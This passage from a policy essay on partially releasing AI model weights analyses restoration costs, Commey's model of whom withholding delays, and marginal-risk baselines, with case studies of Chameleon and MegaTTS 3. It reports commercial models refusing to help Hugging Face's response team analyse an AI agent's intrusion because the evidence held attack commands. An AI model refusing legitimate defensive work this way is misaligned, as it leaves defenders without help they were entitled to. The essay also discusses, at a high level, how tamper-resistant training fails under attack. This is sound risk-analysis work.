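Critics can object that nobody knows a restoration cost until somebody has rebuilt the withheld component. This is largely right, so a developer can use the test to learn that withholding a component is ineffective, but never to confirm that it is effective.

Tests of a defence by its own inventors deserve particular suspicion. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on tamper-resistant training often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best such methods survived only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. Examples and steps are different units, so the comparison is rough. A developer can partly compensate by paying outsiders to run the test and giving them several times the assumed budget, though a pass would still be provisional.

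Publishing a restoration test might help attackers. A developer can reduce that risk by reporting the budget, the general methods and the best score, and showing the scripts and data only to auditors. Secrecy helps most when restoration is neither very cheap nor very expensive, because a good description could then save an attacker the work of finding the method. If the test restored the component for $300, somebody else will probably find the method anyway, so the developer should change the release. If it took $3 million, most people can't afford to repeat it, at least for some years.

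A more serious difficulty is that anyone who rebuilds the withheld components can share them with everyone else. Tse and colleagues divide potential users into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of a model developer. They consider the interaction between these groups more important than any one group, because ordinary users can download what a more capable group has built. B therefore has to be the budget of the richest group likely to publish its work.

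Hosting platforms can make the published copy harder to find by removing it. Kapoor and colleagues think it is feasible to crack down on models tailored to make nonconsensual sexual images of people, but not to stop the spread of the general image generators they are built on. Casper and colleagues are less optimistic about enforcement because platforms with huge numbers of models struggle to identify those that break their rules. Removal may deter casual users, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to keep M(t) above the budget.

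The estimated cost of restoration also goes out of date, but nobody can recall the weights once they are released. The criterion accounts for this only through the developer's choice of H. If costs keep falling at a steady rate, an attacker with any budget can eventually afford any restoration, so no partial release can meet the criterion when the protection has to last indefinitely. A developer who believes that a capability will be just as dangerous in fifteen years should withhold much more than a component, unless it expects defences to be available by then.

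Reviewing the restoration cost after release is still worthwhile, but it can't undo a mistake. If an open-weight model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the only responses Tse and colleagues see are from the wider ecosystem, such as better defences and action by hosting platforms. The developer can also hold back its next model, or release the withheld component if its absence burdens legitimate users and no longer protects anyone.

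Finally, restoration cost doesn't measure harm. Restoring the ability to make mediocre pictures for $4 may matter far less than restoring a laboratory skill for $400,000. Harm influences the choice of B and H, but the formula leaves out the benefits of publishing. The criterion can therefore show that withholding a component fails to protect, but not that a release is wise.

### Whom withholding delays

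Defenders also want access to capable models. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares how long attackers and defenders have to wait for a substitute while a developer restricts a model. Each group finds one at a constant rate of λ per year:

probability of having a substitute by time t = 1 − exp(−λt)

expected delay = 1/λ

An actor usually has several routes to obtaining what was withheld, and the delay ends when the first one succeeds. If the routes are independent, their rates add. Suppose restoration would succeed at a rate of 0.2 a year, another company's release would occur at 0.5, and theft would succeed at 0.1. The total is 0.8, so the expected delay is 1.25 years, although restoration alone would take five years on average. Making restoration impossible would extend the expected delay only to 1.67 years.

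Commey's baseline rates for getting a substitute are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give expected delays of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. These rates are illustrative assumptions, not estimates from data. The delays are averages, and at these rates defenders would still get a substitute first about 42 per cent of the time.

To compare access over the whole future, Commey gives later years less weight, using a discount rate ρ. Somebody who gains access at time T then has exp(−ρT)/ρ discounted years of it. Averaging over all possible values of T gives

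A = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

The fraction λ/(λ + ρ) rises with λ, the rate at which a group finds substitutes. Restriction therefore gives adversaries more access time than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. With the baseline rates and a discount rate ρ of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90. Both would get 2.86 if the developer released the model immediately.

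If the components stay restricted, 61 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders would have a substitute by the end of the first year. Immediate release would raise both figures to 100 per cent, a larger gain for defenders. That doesn't settle whether to release, because opportunistic attackers, who take what is easily available and don't look for substitutes, may go from almost no access to full access. Release is also irreversible, and it can favour sophisticated adversaries if the capability is much more useful for attack than for defence.

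Commey includes these effects in a larger calculation that compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Under the baseline assumptions, early access for defenders ranks slightly ahead of safeguarded open weights. Across 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, safeguarded open weights rank first most often, in 43.6 per cent of cases, but this is a share of the combinations tested, not a probability that openness is right. Controlled access ranks first in 7.7 per cent of combinations when the assumptions have narrow ranges and in 32.3 per cent when Commey widens them.

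None of the four policies is a partial release, but the model can be adapted to one. Publishing some parts gives everyone with the necessary skill a new way to acquire a substitute, which is to restore the withheld component. If skilled criminals do this and small defensive organisations can't, the release raises the adversaries' acquisition rate more than the defenders' and widens the adversaries' lead. If a university group restores the component and publishes it, adversaries and defenders get it on the same day. Commey's formulas don't cover that event, because they assume that the two sides acquire substitutes independently.

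No one has measured λ yet. Commey cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tests in July 2026 as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A model's release date doesn't show how soon a particular group can run it, and Commey warns against treating the two as the same, so this lag doesn't justify a rate of about 2 a year.

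One incident shows how restrictions can hinder defenders. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's response team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. Commey points out that this was not a controlled comparison, so it does not show how often such refusals happen.

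A developer can try to give defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), another model of release timing, finds that welfare depends on the capability gap between defender and adversary rather than on how capable both are. Early access keeps the adversary one generation behind. In Commey's model, the head start succeeds if defenders deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release at time τ:

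probability = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ) × τ))

Here μ is the defenders' deployment rate and λ the adversaries' substitution rate. With the baseline μ of 2.5 and a one-year head start, the probability is 70 per cent. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, it is 11 per cent, and even extending the head start indefinitely barely raises it. A speech developer could apply this by giving the withheld encoder to people who build detectors for fake voices. In 2026, Z.AI released a whole model, GLM-5.3, in similar stages. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners evaluated it first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

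### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Comparing M₀ with M₁ is a narrow version of a more general question: how much risk does a release add to what already exists? Kapoor and colleagues call this marginal risk and propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
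4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk assessment incomplete in six. In their own analyses, they judged the marginal risk to be low for automated detection of software flaws, where attackers already had good tools. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without consent, because people can fine-tune open models to depict a particular person and run them on an ordinary laptop.

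Restoration cost supplies part of the evidence for step 4, and the attacker budget belongs in step 1. The cost criterion doesn't cover the steps on defences. For example, if banks stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, cloned voices do less damage, even though cloning a voice costs the same. Kapoor and colleagues state that even their full framework isn't enough to decide on a release. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits or count what society loses when a developer withholds a model, and it can't cover risks nobody has thought of.

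Most later criticism concerns the baseline. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that many small increases can add up to an unacceptable risk, and asks companies or regulators to set a stable limit first. If each new model raises the existing risk by 5 per cent, twenty releases multiply it by 2.7, although every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) repeats the warning and adds that companies don't share a baseline.

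Open weights make the problem worse because each release stays in the baseline permanently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects judging an open-weight release against a developer's earlier ones, calling this a "slippery slope". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers often don't make clear which they use. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research centre GovAI, finds that some companies' safety policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

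Thinking Machines' decision to release Inkling shows why the comparison is attractive. Models of similar or greater strength were already available to download, so withholding Inkling would have denied attackers very little. The company calls this finding important but not sufficient, and also considered whether Inkling made harmful capabilities easier to use.

The argument that withholding a component is pointless when a free substitute exists has the same weakness. It is correct for each later developer, but the first to publish the capability can't use it, and the tenth can use it only because earlier developers published it. Developers could at least make the accumulation visible by reporting how a release compares with the models available on release day and with those available on a fixed earlier date. Tse and colleagues similarly want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated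 trend should change the threshold for release.

### The criterion applied to two releases

For both Chameleon's image output and MegaTTS 3's voice encoder, most of the inputs are missing. The costs come from earlier sections.

| Input | Chameleon's image output (June 2024) | MegaTTS 3's voice encoder (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to prevent | Not named | "Security issues", not defined |
| Quality that counts as restored, q | Not stated | Not stated |
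| Attacker budget, B | Not stated | Not stated |
| Period of protection, H | Not stated | Not stated |
| Restoration cost | About $4 of computing once the method was known | Unknown |
| Substitute at release | Free generators for plain pictures, unclear for mixed text and pictures | Not established at equal quality |
| Result | Fails at almost any budget | Unknown at release, fails since January 2026 |

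Chameleon fails the criterion even with the guess of $8,000 for two weeks of an engineer's time, because any budget above that is enough. But M₀ was already zero for pictures alone, so the release added little there. For answers that combine text and pictures, the published parts may have opened a new and very cheap route. Whether that mattered depends on the harm Meta had in mind.

Meta hoped that the published models would encourage researchers to design "new detection and mitigation strategies". This suggests that the protection was meant to last until such tools existed, but the company set no date or test for ending it. Before the release, Meta could have asked a few engineers to try restoring the withheld capability by retraining the head. If they had succeeded, Meta would have known that a real barrier required changes to the backbone, and it could have tested those changes in the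 same way.

Whether the omission from MegaTTS 3 passed at release depends on what a replacement would have cost then, and nobody has published that figure. At the lease price used for Chameleon, the final training run for the original encoder and decoder probably cost between $400 and $4,200. If a replacement cost the same, the omission would have failed against a budget of $10,000. But if the first team to build one had to search as much as Kyutai did for Moshi's audio tokenizer, it would have spent between about $46,000 and $470,000, and the omission would have passed.

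The restoration cost has hardly mattered since January 2026, because Qwen3-TTS clones voices for free. Nobody has measured how many casual impersonators and how many legitimate researchers the missing encoder still delays, so Commey's comparison can't yet show which group the omission delays more.

### What a release report would have to contain

A developer who wants outsiders to check a partial release would have to publish the inputs that are missing from both cases:

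- The withheld capability, the harm it could do and the test score that counts as restored.
- The groups that might misuse it, with a budget in money, skill and time for each. The report should also name the richest group likely to publish a restored version.
- The length of time for which the capability needs protection, and what is supposed to have changed by the end of it.
- The release-day cost of restoration, substitutes, training from scratch and theft, with the prices behind each figure. Theft may only allow a rough range.
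- The restoration tests, including who ran them, the methods they tried, the money and hours they spent, and the best score they reached.
- The assumed yearly fall in cost and the margin left for error.
- The probability that each group, including defenders, will have the capability by a stated date, with and without the release. Commey recommends this comparison for release decisions generally.
- The added risk compared with current models and with a fixed earlier date.
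- The benefits of publishing the parts, and the legitimate uses that the omission prevents.
- The events that would reopen the decision.

For the last item, Commey suggests new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people have removed the safeguards, and defenders failing to deploy promised protection. For a partial release, a public copy of the restored component is the obvious addition. Tse and colleagues would also repeat the tests whenever the developer changes the training data, the architecture, the tools a model can use or how the model is released. A result for a 7-billion-parameter model with a disabled output head therefore wouldn't apply to the next version, even if the developer disabled the head in the same way.
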